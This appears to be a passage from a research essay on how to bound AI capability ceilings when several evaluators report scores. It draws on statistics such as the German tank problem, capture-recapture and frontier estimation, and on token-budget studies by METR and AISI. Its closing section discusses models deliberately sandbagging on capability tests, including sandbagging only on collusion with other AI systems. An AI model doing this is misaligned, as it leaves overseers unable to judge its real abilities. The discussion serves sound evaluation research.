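It is hard to be sure that E rose. An evaluator's overall limit is the lowest of several limits, such as those set by the token budget, the harness and the prompts. Raising one has no effect if another is lower. When METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, the time horizon barely changed, which suggested that the token budget had not been the obstacle. The prompts or the harness might still have been holding the model back, so the result didn't show that the model was at its ceiling. A flat result can identify the ceiling for people who have more tokens but are otherwise limited to the same methods, which is a much narrower resource class.

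A rising score is easier to interpret. AISI measured much shorter hacking time horizons at 2.5 million tokens than at 50 million, so the smaller budget must have been limiting the results. Token budgets are the easiest limit to study this way because evaluators set them in advance and can vary them at will, while nobody has a comparable scale for prompt quality.

Explanatory variables, such as a patient's age, can sometimes help too. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which these variables let researchers recover the hidden distributions that Tsiatis had shown could not be recovered from the observed events alone. The analyst has to assume that one of two common families of statistical models is correct. The analyst also has to know which event came first, so evaluators would still need to find out which scores were cut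 off.

To estimate the ceilings of many models, evaluators also need to set testing budgets that are unrelated to those ceilings. In practice, they may spend the most on models that do well in early trials. A model that looks weak then gets a small budget and a low score, and its ceiling stays hidden even if the early trial was misleading. Giving every model the same budget avoids this problem but hides any ability that would take a larger budget to reveal. Assigning budgets at random would avoid both problems if some budgets were large enough for models to stop improving.

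## What several lower bounds imply when evaluators fall short independently

Three valid lower bounds of 5.8, 6.0 and 6.1 hours imply, without any new assumptions, that the ceiling is at least 6.1 hours. The two lower scores don't raise this bound, and any ceiling of 6.1 hours or more is consistent with all three.

*Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) gives the general rule that when several pairs of lower and upper limits apply to the same quantity, it must lie between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Manski's three doctors had limits of both kinds, so combining their records narrowed the range from both ends. Evaluators' scores are only lower limits, so another score can only narrow the range from below.

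The rule applies only when all the scores concern the same model, tasks, success rate and resource class. Some mismatches are harmless. A floor that someone reached with $500 also holds for anyone with $5,000 and otherwise the same means, who could choose to spend only $500. But a floor reached with $5,000 may not hold for someone with only $500.

The average of the scores, about 5.97 hours, doesn't estimate the ceiling, because a valid score can only be too low. Surveyors average their measurements of a hill because their errors go in both directions. If a fourth evaluator used a poor harness and reported 3 hours, the average would drop to 5.2 hours, although the model hadn't changed. The new score would still be consistent with the others, since a model that can do at least 6.1 hours can also do at least 3. ARC Prize's two results for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 62.7% and 98.6%, average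 about 81%, which the model didn't score with either harness.

The combined floor is the highest single score, so that score needs the most checking. If cheating or leaked tasks inflated it, the floor may be wrong even if every other score is sound. If each of ten scores has an independent 5% chance of being inflated, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is, and an inflated score is more likely than the others to be the highest.

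### Luck in the highest score

Even scores reported honestly include some luck, and the highest score tends to be the luckiest. Suppose three evaluators would each report 5 hours with unlimited tasks and runs, but their actual results have error bars of a factor of two in each direction, like METR's. The highest of the three results will typically be about 6.7 hours. With ten such evaluators, it will typically be about 8.5 hours, above the 8-hour threshold even though none of them really got the model past 5.

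Chernozhukov and colleagues found the same problem in economics, where researchers who take the highest of several estimated lower limits often end up with a range that is much too narrow. Their solution is to lower each estimate by a multiple of its standard error and then take the highest. The multiple must be large enough to cover all the estimates at once.

With three scores, the analyst can simply divide the 5% risk of error equally among them, calculating a one-sided 98.3% lower limit for each instead of the usual 95%. The chance that any of the three limits is too high is then at most 5%, so the analyst can use the highest as the joint lower limit. With error bars of a factor of two, scores of 5.8, 6.0 and 6.1 hours give limits of 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9 hours. The joint lower limit is therefore 2.9 hours, compared with 3.4 if the analyst ignores that 6.1 was the highest of three scores.

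After this correction, the highest score doesn't always give the highest lower bound. If the error bars on the 5.8-hour score were only 10% in each direction, its corrected lower bound would be 5.2 hours, well above the one from the less precise 6.1-hour score.

Averaging is useful here because it cancels some of the luck. The average of the three long-run scores is still a floor, since the ceiling can't be lower than any of them. If the errors are independent, a 95% lower limit on the average (taken on a logarithmic scale) is 4.3 hours, which is a better floor than 2.9 hours. Averaging would help less if the evaluators used the same tasks, because they would share the luck of the task selection. The analyst has to choose the method before seeing the scores, because picking whichever gives the higher floor would bring back the original bias.

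### Evaluators who sometimes come close

Estimating an upper limit requires an assumption about how evaluators fall short. The most favourable one is that they fall short independently and that each has some chance of getting very near the ceiling. If that chance is p, the highest of n scores gets that near with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and nobody needs to know which evaluator did well. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of coming within 5% of the ceiling, the highest score will be that close 49% of the time with three evaluators, 89% with ten and 99% with twenty.

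This is a good reason to want many evaluators, and to pay attention if the highest score stops rising as more of them test the model. Estimating the ceiling from these scores requires a more specific assumption about how large the shortfalls are. In the best-known example of this kind of estimate, the Allies used serial numbers on captured tanks to estimate German tank production during the Second World War.

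Suppose the tanks are numbered from 1 upwards, and the army captures five at random, and the highest number among them is 100. The other 95 numbers up to 100 fall into five gaps, with an average of 19 in each. The gap above 100 should be about the same size on average, so the estimate is 119 tanks. *Generalizing the German Tank Problem* (Lee and Miller, 2022) compares wartime estimates with the German records. For August 1942, the statisticians estimated production at 327 tanks a month and conventional intelligence estimated it at 1,550. The true figure was 342. The statisticians were less accurate for June 1940, when they estimated 169 and the true figure was 122, but the conventional intelligence estimate was 1,000.

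The version for scores assumes that each one is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the ceiling C. The chance that all n scores are at most x is then

P(highest score ≤ x) = (x/C)ⁿ

On average, the highest score is n/(n + 1) of the ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, one therefore multiplies the highest score by (n + 1)/n, which for the three evaluators gives 4/3 × 6.1, or 8.1 hours. For a 95% upper limit, one looks for the ceiling at which a highest score of 6.1 or less would turn up only 5% of the time:

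(6.1/C)³ = 0.05, so C = 6.1/0.05^(1/3) = 16.6 hours

The results depend heavily on how many evaluators there are.

| Evaluators, with a highest score of 6.1 hours | Estimated ceiling | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 hours | 122 hours |
| 3 | 8.1 hours | 16.6 hours |
| 5 | 7.3 hours | 11.1 hours |
| 10 | 6.7 hours | 8.2 hours |
| 20 | 6.4 hours | 7.1 hours |

So even if this model were right, the three scores would not show that the AI model is below the 8-hour threshold. Showing that would take twelve evaluators, none with a score above 6.1. Ten would not quite be enough.

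France (2026), in *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, applies the same formulas to a flying robot that searches for the source of a smell. To decide whether it has arrived, the robot compares its current reading with the upper limit on the strongest concentration in the air. France also gives a Bayesian version, with a prior that favours no particular scale. Applied to the three scores, it gives a probability of (6.1/8)³, or 44%, that the ceiling is above 8 hours.

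These formulas rely almost entirely on the highest score. Lee and Miller tried combining it with the second-highest and found that the best weight for the second-highest was zero. Doubling the average would also give the right answer in the long run, but France calculates that with 20 readings its standard error is 12.9%, compared with 4.8% for the method based on the highest reading.

The number n must count only independent attempts. A slow chemical sensor may report the same puff of odour several times, and France warns that counting these repeats will make the upper limit too low. Similarly, three evaluators who borrowed one another's harness and prompts might count as little more than one, and the upper limit with one evaluator is 122 hours.

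### Scores too close together

The tank analysts could check whether their sample was representative. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the work began with markings from about 2,000 tyres. Almost 60% came from aircraft tyres, which made up only about 15% of production, because many had come from planes shot down over Britain. The analysts separated the aircraft tyres from the others and then found that each major manufacturer's share of the sample matched its estimated share of output. When they moved on to tanks, they noticed that different designs never shared a block of 100 numbers. This left unused numbers at the end of some blocks, so taking the highest number as the total would have counted tanks that didn't exist.

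Nobody can check the distribution of elicitation gaps in this way, but the scores can still show that an assumed distribution is wrong. The three evaluators' scores fit the uniform model badly.

Under that model, once we know that the highest score is 6.1 hours, each of the other two is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6.1. Scores of about 2, 4 and 6 hours would be typical. The chance that one of the lower scores falls within 0.3 hours of the highest is 0.3/6.1, or 4.9%. The chance that both do is

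(0.3/6.1)² = 0.0024

or about 1 in 400. This doesn't depend on the ceiling, so the poor fit would remain whether the ceiling was 7 hours or 70. We might have been equally struck by some other pattern in the scores, which makes the coincidence a little less remarkable than 1 in 400 suggests, but it is still hard to believe that these evaluators had wide, independent shortfalls.

The evaluators may all have been better than the uniform model assumes. One way to represent this is to let the chance that a score is at most x be (x/C)ᵃ, where C is the ceiling. Setting a = 1 gives the uniform model, and larger values of a bring the scores closer to the ceiling.

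| Value of a | Share of the ceiling that a typical evaluator reaches | Chance that both lower scores are this close to the highest | 95% upper limit on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.24% | 16.6 hours |
| 5 | 87% | 5% | 7.4 hours |
| 20 | 97% | 40% | 6.4 hours |

If the evaluators fell short independently, there is good reason to find their agreement reassuring, because scores this close together are likely only if all three got near the ceiling. In the last two rows, the model is below the 8-hour threshold. Those limits treat a as known. Three scores are too few to estimate a well, but they do favour the larger values.

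This reasoning depends on the evaluators falling short independently. If they don't, their scores may agree because of a shared limit, a restriction common to several evaluators that stops all their scores at about the same level. For example, if three evaluators all use a token budget that runs out on tasks longer than about 6 hours, a model with a 40-hour ceiling could easily score 5.8, 6.0 and 6.1 hours. Close agreement is likely both when there is a shared limit and when the gaps between the scores and the model's ceiling are small, so telling these cases apart requires information about what the evaluators had in common.

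France's robot can run into a shared limit too. If the maximum concentration its sensor can register is below that of the source, the highest readings will all be the same, and the robot may identify its position as the source too early. France considers this usually acceptable, because a sensor at its maximum is probably close to the source. An evaluator whose scores have stopped rising can't assume that they are close to the model's ceiling.

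### What economists assume about the best firms

Economists have a similar problem when they estimate how much a firm could produce. They define the production frontier as the largest output achievable from given inputs (*Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, 2010), but they observe only what firms actually produce. Inputs correspond to a resource class, the frontier to the ceiling, and a firm's inefficiency to the elicitation gap.

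A common method, data envelopment analysis, draws a boundary around the best performers in the data. Firms on the boundary show what is possible, so without random error the real frontier is at least that far out and could be further. *Frontier improvement in the DEA models* (2018) calls this the most pessimistic estimate of the technology under convexity, which is roughly the assumption that any mixture of two possible production plans is also possible. Random error can push the boundary too far out, for the same reason that the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

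Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2025), in *Assignment at the Frontier*, identify the assumption that lets economists treat the best performers as the frontier itself. Their basic model is

output = frontier − shortfall, where the shortfall is never negative

Some methods for estimating a production frontier assume that, for any given inputs, some firms have shortfalls arbitrarily close to zero. The highest observed output at those inputs then approaches the frontier as data accumulates. This holds even if inefficient firms choose different inputs from efficient ones, which is an advantage over methods that compare averages. For AI tests, the equivalent assumption is that some evaluators in each resource class come arbitrarily close to the ceiling.

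The assumption can fail for some inputs and hold for others. In Ben-Moshe and Genesove's example, firms that choose a poor mix of inputs always use them badly too, so no firm with that mix is near the frontier. Similarly, if the only teams that test with very large budgets are always in a hurry, the best score at those budgets could be far below the ceiling. We can sometimes detect such a failure in the data. A larger budget can't lower the ceiling, so if the best score with $10,000 is lower than the best with $1,000, and nothing else differs, the $10,000 score must be below the ceiling for that budget.

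When few firms are near the frontier, estimates of inefficiency can depend more on the assumption than on the data. Ben-Moshe and Genesove fitted the distribution of inefficiency among Colombian food manufacturers with and without requiring at least a small share of firms to be close to the frontier. The two fitted distributions had a similar overall shape but very different averages, and the fit without the requirement gave implausibly large inefficiency.

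They also derive a lower bound on the average shortfall that works even if no firm is near the frontier. Shortfalls can't be negative, so if they vary a lot, some of them must be large. If their distribution is symmetric, the average shortfall is at least one standard deviation. Under that assumption, if the scores of a large group of evaluators had a standard deviation of 2 hours, beyond what luck would explain, their average shortfall would be at least 2 hours. The three scores in the example have a standard deviation of only about 0.12 hours, so the most this bound could show is that the average shortfall is at least a few minutes. Wide disagreement between evaluators is evidence of large shortfalls, but close agreement is compatible with both small and large ones.

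Ben-Moshe and Genesove note that if every firm has at least the same minimum shortfall, whatever its inputs, the data can show the shape of the frontier but not its height. Their example is a regulation that costs every firm at least a certain amount. Similarly, if every evaluator fell at least 30 hours short of the ceiling, their scores could look exactly like those of evaluators who had reached it, and adding a hundred more with the same minimum shortfall would not help distinguish the two cases.

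## Why evaluators with the same limits can agree far below the ceiling

The three scores of about 6 hours could agree because every evaluator came near the model's ceiling, or because a shared limit, such as the same token budget, kept all three well below it. The evaluators may also have fallen far short for unrelated reasons and reached similar scores by luck.

An official with an 8-hour threshold can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly the agreement suggests that the evaluators were near the ceiling. The official assigns each explanation a probability before seeing the scores, multiplies it by the chance of such close agreement if that explanation were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

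### What agreement can change

Suppose the official starts with a probability of 0.3 that the evaluators were near the ceiling, 0.3 that they had a shared limit and 0.4 that they had wide independent shortfalls. Suppose also that close agreement has a probability of 0.5 in each of the first two cases and 0.0024, the figure from the uniform model, in the third.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of close agreement | Product | Probability after |
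|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.498 |
| Shared limit | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.498 |
| Wide independent shortfalls | 0.40 | 0.0024 | 0.00096 | 0.003 |

The agreement almost rules out wide independent shortfalls, so the 40% probability the official had given them is split equally between the other two explanations. The official's confidence that the evaluators were near the ceiling rises from 30% to 50%, but the probability of a shared limit rises just as much.

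More agreement of the same kind can't raise the 50% any further. The near-ceiling and shared-limit explanations predict the same scores, so the scores can't change the ratio between them. If p is the starting probability of being near the ceiling and q is that of a shared limit, agreement can raise p to at most

p / (p + q)

The result therefore depends heavily on what the official believed beforehand.

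| Near the ceiling, before | Shared limit, before | Independent shortfalls, before | Near the ceiling, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 83% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 55% | 40% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every row. An official who starts at 50% and 10% ends up fairly confident, at 83%, because they already had reason to think a shared limit unlikely. They may have known that the evaluators used different harnesses and very different budgets.

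Close agreement makes it more likely that the evaluators were near the ceiling if, and only if, it is more probable in that case than on average under the other explanations. The average weights each explanation by its probability before the agreement was observed. In the first row, the average is about 22%, well below the 50% for evaluators near the ceiling, so agreement is evidence that they were near it. In the row without independent shortfalls, the average is also 50%, so agreement changes nothing.

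Close agreement between evaluators can even be evidence against their scores being near the ceiling. A shared hard cap may stop every score at almost the same point, whereas evaluators near the ceiling could still differ a little in skill. Suppose the official starts with a 50% probability that the scores are near the ceiling, 40% that a shared limit holds them down, and 10% that the evaluators fell short independently. If a shared limit would produce close agreement 90% of the time, seeing close agreement lowers the probability that the scores are near the ceiling from 50% to 41%.

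One more evaluator under the same limit adds almost nothing. If a fourth also reports about 6 hours, this could at most eliminate the remaining 0.3% probability of independent shortfalls. In the first example, that would raise the probability of being near the ceiling from 49.8% to 50%.

The three scores are also closer together than their error bars would suggest. If each had an independent error of up to a factor of two, as METR's scores usually do, three evaluators measuring the same quantity would get results this close only about once in 180 tries. Much of that error comes from the choice of tasks, so evaluators who use the same tasks share that part of it. The most likely explanation is therefore that the evaluators used mostly the same tasks. That alone wouldn't lower the scores, but teams that borrow a suite may well also borrow its harness and token budget, which could.

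### Two testers who find the same flaws

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. The same method works for flaws in software. Suppose two testers each find 40 flaws, including 32 that both found. The second tester therefore found 80% of the first tester's flaws. If the second tester also found 80% of all the flaws, the total is 40/0.8, or 50. Together the testers found 48 different flaws, so only two seem to be missing.

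This calculation is called the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) describes how researchers use related methods to combine several incomplete surveys and estimate how many people have a disease. The reasoning, as *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains, is that individuals turn up on several lists more often when the population is small. Close agreement between the testers therefore looks like a sign that little remains to be found.

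Suppose the software has another 150 flaws that neither tester's method can detect. Each tester would still find 40, with 32 in common, so the estimate would still be 50, although the true total would be 200.

The estimate can be badly wrong even if every flaw can be found. Suppose there are 40 easy flaws, each of which a tester has an 89% chance of finding, and 110 hard ones, each with a 4% chance. Two testers working separately would on average find 40 flaws each, with about 32 in common. The estimate would again be 50 flaws, when there are 150.

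Estimates made from only two lists, with no other information, usually assume that the lists are independent (*drpop*, 2021). A second tester who copied the first would violate this assumption completely. All 40 flaws would be on both lists, and the formula would give a total of 40, with none left to find.

The statistician Anne Chao showed in 1987 how to get a lower bound on the total when some individuals are harder to catch than others. For two equally skilled testers, let p be the chance that either one finds a particular flaw, and let p differ from flaw to flaw. Both testers miss the flaw with probability (1 − p)², exactly one finds it with probability 2p(1 − p), and both find it with probability p². Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the expected numbers of flaws that neither, exactly one and both of them find. A standard result in algebra, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, then gives

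f₀ ≥ f₁² / (4f₂)

In the example, 16 flaws are on one list only and 32 are on both, so the estimated minimum number of missed flaws is 16²/(4 × 32), or 2. Adding the 48 flaws the testers found gives 50, the same number as before, but it now means "at least 50". Each undetectable flaw has p = 0 and adds one to f₀ without changing f₁ or f₂, so the inequality still holds with 150 of them. The counts in any one search vary by chance, so the estimated bound can be too high.

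When two evaluators agree about a model's abilities, their findings still give only a lower bound. The overlap between those findings can suggest that a little more remains to be found, but it can't set an upper limit on abilities that neither evaluator's methods could reveal.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) points out that models can fit the same lists equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals, because each makes a different assumption about the individuals that nobody saw. The data can't test that assumption. The paper recommends that researchers give no estimate if they can't find a suitable assumption for their data.

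### Mistakes that separate teams share

Physicists have measured the same constants many times, so earlier estimates can be checked against later ones. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In figures given by the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98% confidence intervals, when only 2% should have. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%.

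These figures show that the errors were larger than physicists thought, but they do not show that different laboratories made the same error. The speed of light is a better example of laboratories sharing an error. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed recent measurements, which agreed well with one another, and recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so he was off by about four times his stated uncertainty. Combining more measurements that were too low would have narrowed his error bars without bringing him closer to the right answer.

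Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by different teams, and follow the majority. This makes errors very rare if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work, and ran each program on a million random test cases.

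Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed together.

The students hadn't copied one another's mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every fault that several programs shared appeared at both universities. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the two comparisons give different results in borderline cases. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

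Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They also warned that their result, which came from one small program, might not extend to others. Most of the students had little professional experience, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer among them also shared several faults with other versions. Supporters of the method criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argued more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could be large enough to justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

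AI evaluators who never speak to each other could share a blind spot in the same way. They have often read the same papers on prompting, and their harnesses may all fail on a task that confuses a model in an unusual way. The analogy has limits. At most one program failed on 99.87% of the test cases, so agreement between the programs was usually a good sign that they were right. The experimenters knew this because they could check against a heavily tested reference program, but evaluators have no such reference for a model's ceiling.

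### When another test is worth having

If counting evaluators isn't enough, we need a way to tell which additional tests are useful. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed one in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). A new test adds support for a hypothesis when it could have exposed a rival explanation that the earlier tests hadn't ruled out. For this to be possible, the hypothesis and the rival must predict different results.

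When the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water in 1827, one explanation was that they were alive. He tried powdered glass and rock, and those particles moved too, so life couldn't be the explanation. Examining pollen from a hundred more plants wouldn't have ruled out life, because living particles would presumably have moved every time.

The three evaluators may agree because they share a limit, rather than because the model can do no better. Suppose they all used the same token budget. A fourth evaluator with that budget would add little, even if it were in another country and had different staff and its own software. One of the original evaluators could learn much more by running the same tasks again with 20 times the tokens.

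Suppose the rerun has an 80% chance of giving about 6 hours again if the evaluators were near the ceiling, but only a 10% chance if a shared limit had stopped them. A second score of about 6 hours would then raise the probability that they were near the ceiling from 50% to 89%. A hundred more evaluators under the old budget could not change that probability nearly as much.

The 10% figure assumes that the shared limit was the token budget, not the harness or the kind of access the developer allows. If there is only an even chance that the extra tokens removed the real limit, a second score of about 6 raises the probability to 64%.

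A valid score of 20 hours would instead show that the original evaluators' scores were not near the ceiling, as long as the larger budget is within the resource class.

### Limits that real evaluators report

How likely evaluators are to share a limit depends on what they had in common, and their own reports are the best place to find that out. A condition they share is a shared limit only if it lowers their scores.

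Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock (2026) finds that they often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. He proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its replies. At the highest, they can also examine its internal workings and get comprehensive information about it. He argues that more access can reduce false negatives (tests that miss an ability the model has) but can also create security risks and more work for evaluators and developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

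METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, is an example of testing under these conditions. METR (2026) had API access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks to assess how much it might speed up AI research. METR called the evaluation preliminary. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found moderate gains over Claude Fable 5.1 rather than a sudden jump, and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

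Ten business days is about as long as METR's standard testing takes, so there was probably little time left to develop a better harness. This doesn't show that more time would have raised the results. If two other evaluators had also been given ten days, we would still need evidence that the shared deadline had affected all three scores.

One of METR's five tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model quickly. Public tasks let different teams compare their results, but evaluators who use the same task share any flaw in it. If the grader rejects a correct but unusual solution, every evaluator who uses that grader will record a failure. If the answers have leaked into training data, all the scores may be too high, and agreement between them won't reveal the problem.

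API access can also vary. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. The railfree version and the chain of thought could help an evaluator tell a refusal from a lack of ability. So two evaluators who both report "API access" may have had quite different opportunities to find what a model can do.

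OpenAI also gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex harness. If several assessors followed it, they would share a harness and any weaknesses it has. METR used its own harness for the time horizon it reported, and its report doesn't show what other assessors did.

A shared harness can hold scores down. If three teams had each tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness at maximum effort, they would probably have agreed closely on a score of about 63%, 36 points below what the model scored with the Provider Adapter harness. But a shared harness may have little effect. METR found no clear gain when it replaced its own harnesses with commercial ones, which makes it less likely that the harness is holding scores down on METR's software tasks.

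Some evaluators get much deeper access than an API provides. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. However, the study was about the pace of the company's research, not the ceiling of a particular model.

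Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who puts the computing power that AI companies spend on using their own models at "like 10,000x" what ordinary users have. The figure is loose, but if the gap is anywhere near that large, outside evaluators all work with far less computing power than developers. Close agreement between them might then be a good guide to what ordinary customers can do with a model but a poor guide to what its developer can do.

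### Two evaluators raise their budgets

The best evidence of a limit that affected more than one evaluator comes from hacking tests. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published a joint study of token and turn budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each organisation ran some of its own private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one cycle of the model acting and seeing the result. They tested models released in or before November 2025.

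Success rates rose in both evaluators' tests, and newer models gained more than older ones. The study concludes that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. Extra budget had rarely helped earlier models much, because they lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. A budget that was generous for one generation of models can therefore limit the next, even if evaluators change nothing.

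In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Evaluators with moderately different budgets can therefore get similar scores even when all their budgets are small compared with what the model can use. If each doubling adds 3 points, for example, scores from budgets of 2 million, 2.5 million and 3 million tokens would differ by less than 2 points, while a budget of 50 million would score about 13 points higher than the 2.5 million budget.

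Most people who wanted to exceed the usual budgets could afford to. At 50 million tokens, an AISI run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easier tasks to nearly $100 for some of the hardest. A budget of a few million tokens is therefore a limit of the test, not of users' resources, since even an amateur hacker could pay for more. Testing is expensive for evaluators because they repeat many tasks many times.

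The study shows that ordinary budgets were holding down results at two separate organisations, AISI and Irregular. Under those conditions, a third and fourth evaluator with ordinary budgets would add little evidence about a model's limits. The study doesn't show that the two had been reporting matching scores, since their tasks were private and different and their success rates weren't directly comparable. Both also raised their budgets in a similar way, using tools that let a model keep track of a long history, so a weakness in that approach could still affect both sets of results.

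The samples were too small to measure success rates precisely, and AISI couldn't separate the harness's contribution from the model's. AISI was also unsure whether the findings would hold outside hacking, and cited METR's results as a sign that they might not for some software tasks. AISI's later study of several benchmarks supports that doubt, since extra tokens barely raised scores on some of them.

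To choose a budget, Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget the model hardly ever succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget where this cost is lowest.

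Choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success avoids waste, but it's a poor way to find a model's ceiling. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts that cost $2 each, and in 40% of attempts that cost $6 each. The cost per success is $10 with the smaller budget and $15 with the larger one, so an evaluator using this method would choose the smaller budget, although the model succeeds twice as often with the larger one. If several evaluators used this method, they would probably choose similar budgets, and their scores could agree for that reason.

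AISI recommends that evaluators publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and notes that only some do. Without those details, an official who reads three scores of about 6 hours can't tell whether to put the probability of a shared limit at 10% or 55%. In the examples above, raising that probability from 10% to 55% lowered confidence that the evaluators were near the ceiling from 83% to 8%.

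## What evidence could limit capability from above

To conclude that the model the three evaluators tested is below the 8-hour threshold, an official needs a reason to think that nobody in the relevant resource class could get it past 8 hours. The scores can support that upper limit only when combined with an assumption about what the tests missed, and the limit is no more reliable than that assumption.

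### Scores that stop rising

If a model's score stays the same as its token budget grows, the model may have reached its ceiling. In AISI's study of token budgets, HealthBench came closest to this pattern. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added almost nothing to their scores.

Treating that plateau as an upper limit assumes that only the token budget could have been limiting the scores, and that scores wouldn't rise again at untested budgets.

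AISI's test setup also held down scores on HealthBench. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens across ten separate attempts, the chance of at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. Letting a model revise its answer within a run added 14 points on average, mostly within the first three submissions. Only someone who can recognise a good answer, such as a doctor, would benefit from the extra attempts.

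Most of the extra tokens also went unused. AISI stopped a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row, and this rule ended at least 99.5% of the HealthBench runs. The flat scores therefore show little about what the models could have done with 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the scores may have been flat because the models lacked the medical knowledge, the grader could no longer distinguish good answers from better ones, or the harness did not suit the task. Only a lack of knowledge would be a limit of the models themselves.

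A curve of score against token budget can also flatten and then rise again. Suppose 60% of the tasks in a suite need less than 1 million tokens and the rest need more than 100 million. A model able to do them all would score 60% at every budget in between, and an evaluator who stopped at 50 million would see the plateau but not the later rise.

A plateau is better evidence of a ceiling if the score also stays flat when evaluators change the harness, the feedback and the number of attempts. Even then, the evidence covers only the methods they tried.

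### Testers who stand in for attackers

Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, written for the research organisation Redwood Research, treats a capability evaluation as a way to find an upper limit. This works only if the testers are at least as able as the people they stand in for. If such testers can't get dangerous work out of the model, those people presumably can't either.

In Clymer's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. Whether the limit holds then depends mostly on how the two groups compare in labour and skill, which people can judge without knowing the model's maximum capability.

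The comparison works only for a fixed resource class. No team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which might publish a much better harness next year. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test with each new method and respond if the results become more worrying. Once it has released the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), it can't take them back, and the old test doesn't show what people will be able to do with later methods.

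A small team of skilled testers can be less likely to find a prompt that works than a large group of amateurs. If 100 skilled testers each have an independent 2% chance of finding one, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them succeeds. With 1,000 amateurs who each have an independent 0.5% chance, it is 99%. Clymer's contractors avoid this problem because they outnumber the terrorists, but a similar team might not be a good substitute for the much larger number of people who commit fraud.

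All of this concerns putting an upper bound on what people could do with a model, which Clymer calls human-bounding elicitation. He uses the term generalization-bounding elicitation for putting an upper bound on how dangerously the model itself might behave if something in real use brings out an ability that the tests didn't. Better testers may not help with this second bound, because a model could deliberately underperform for all of them.

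The developer has to test a version of the model that won't hold back. One option is a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions, including harmful ones. This training should remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because it would show up often enough during training for the developer to correct it. The training may not correct a model that underperforms on only a few important tasks.

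The developer can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Clymer describes how this might fail when the developer trains on five dangerous tasks and tests on five others. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and collusion is one of the test tasks, the training never corrects the sandbagging.

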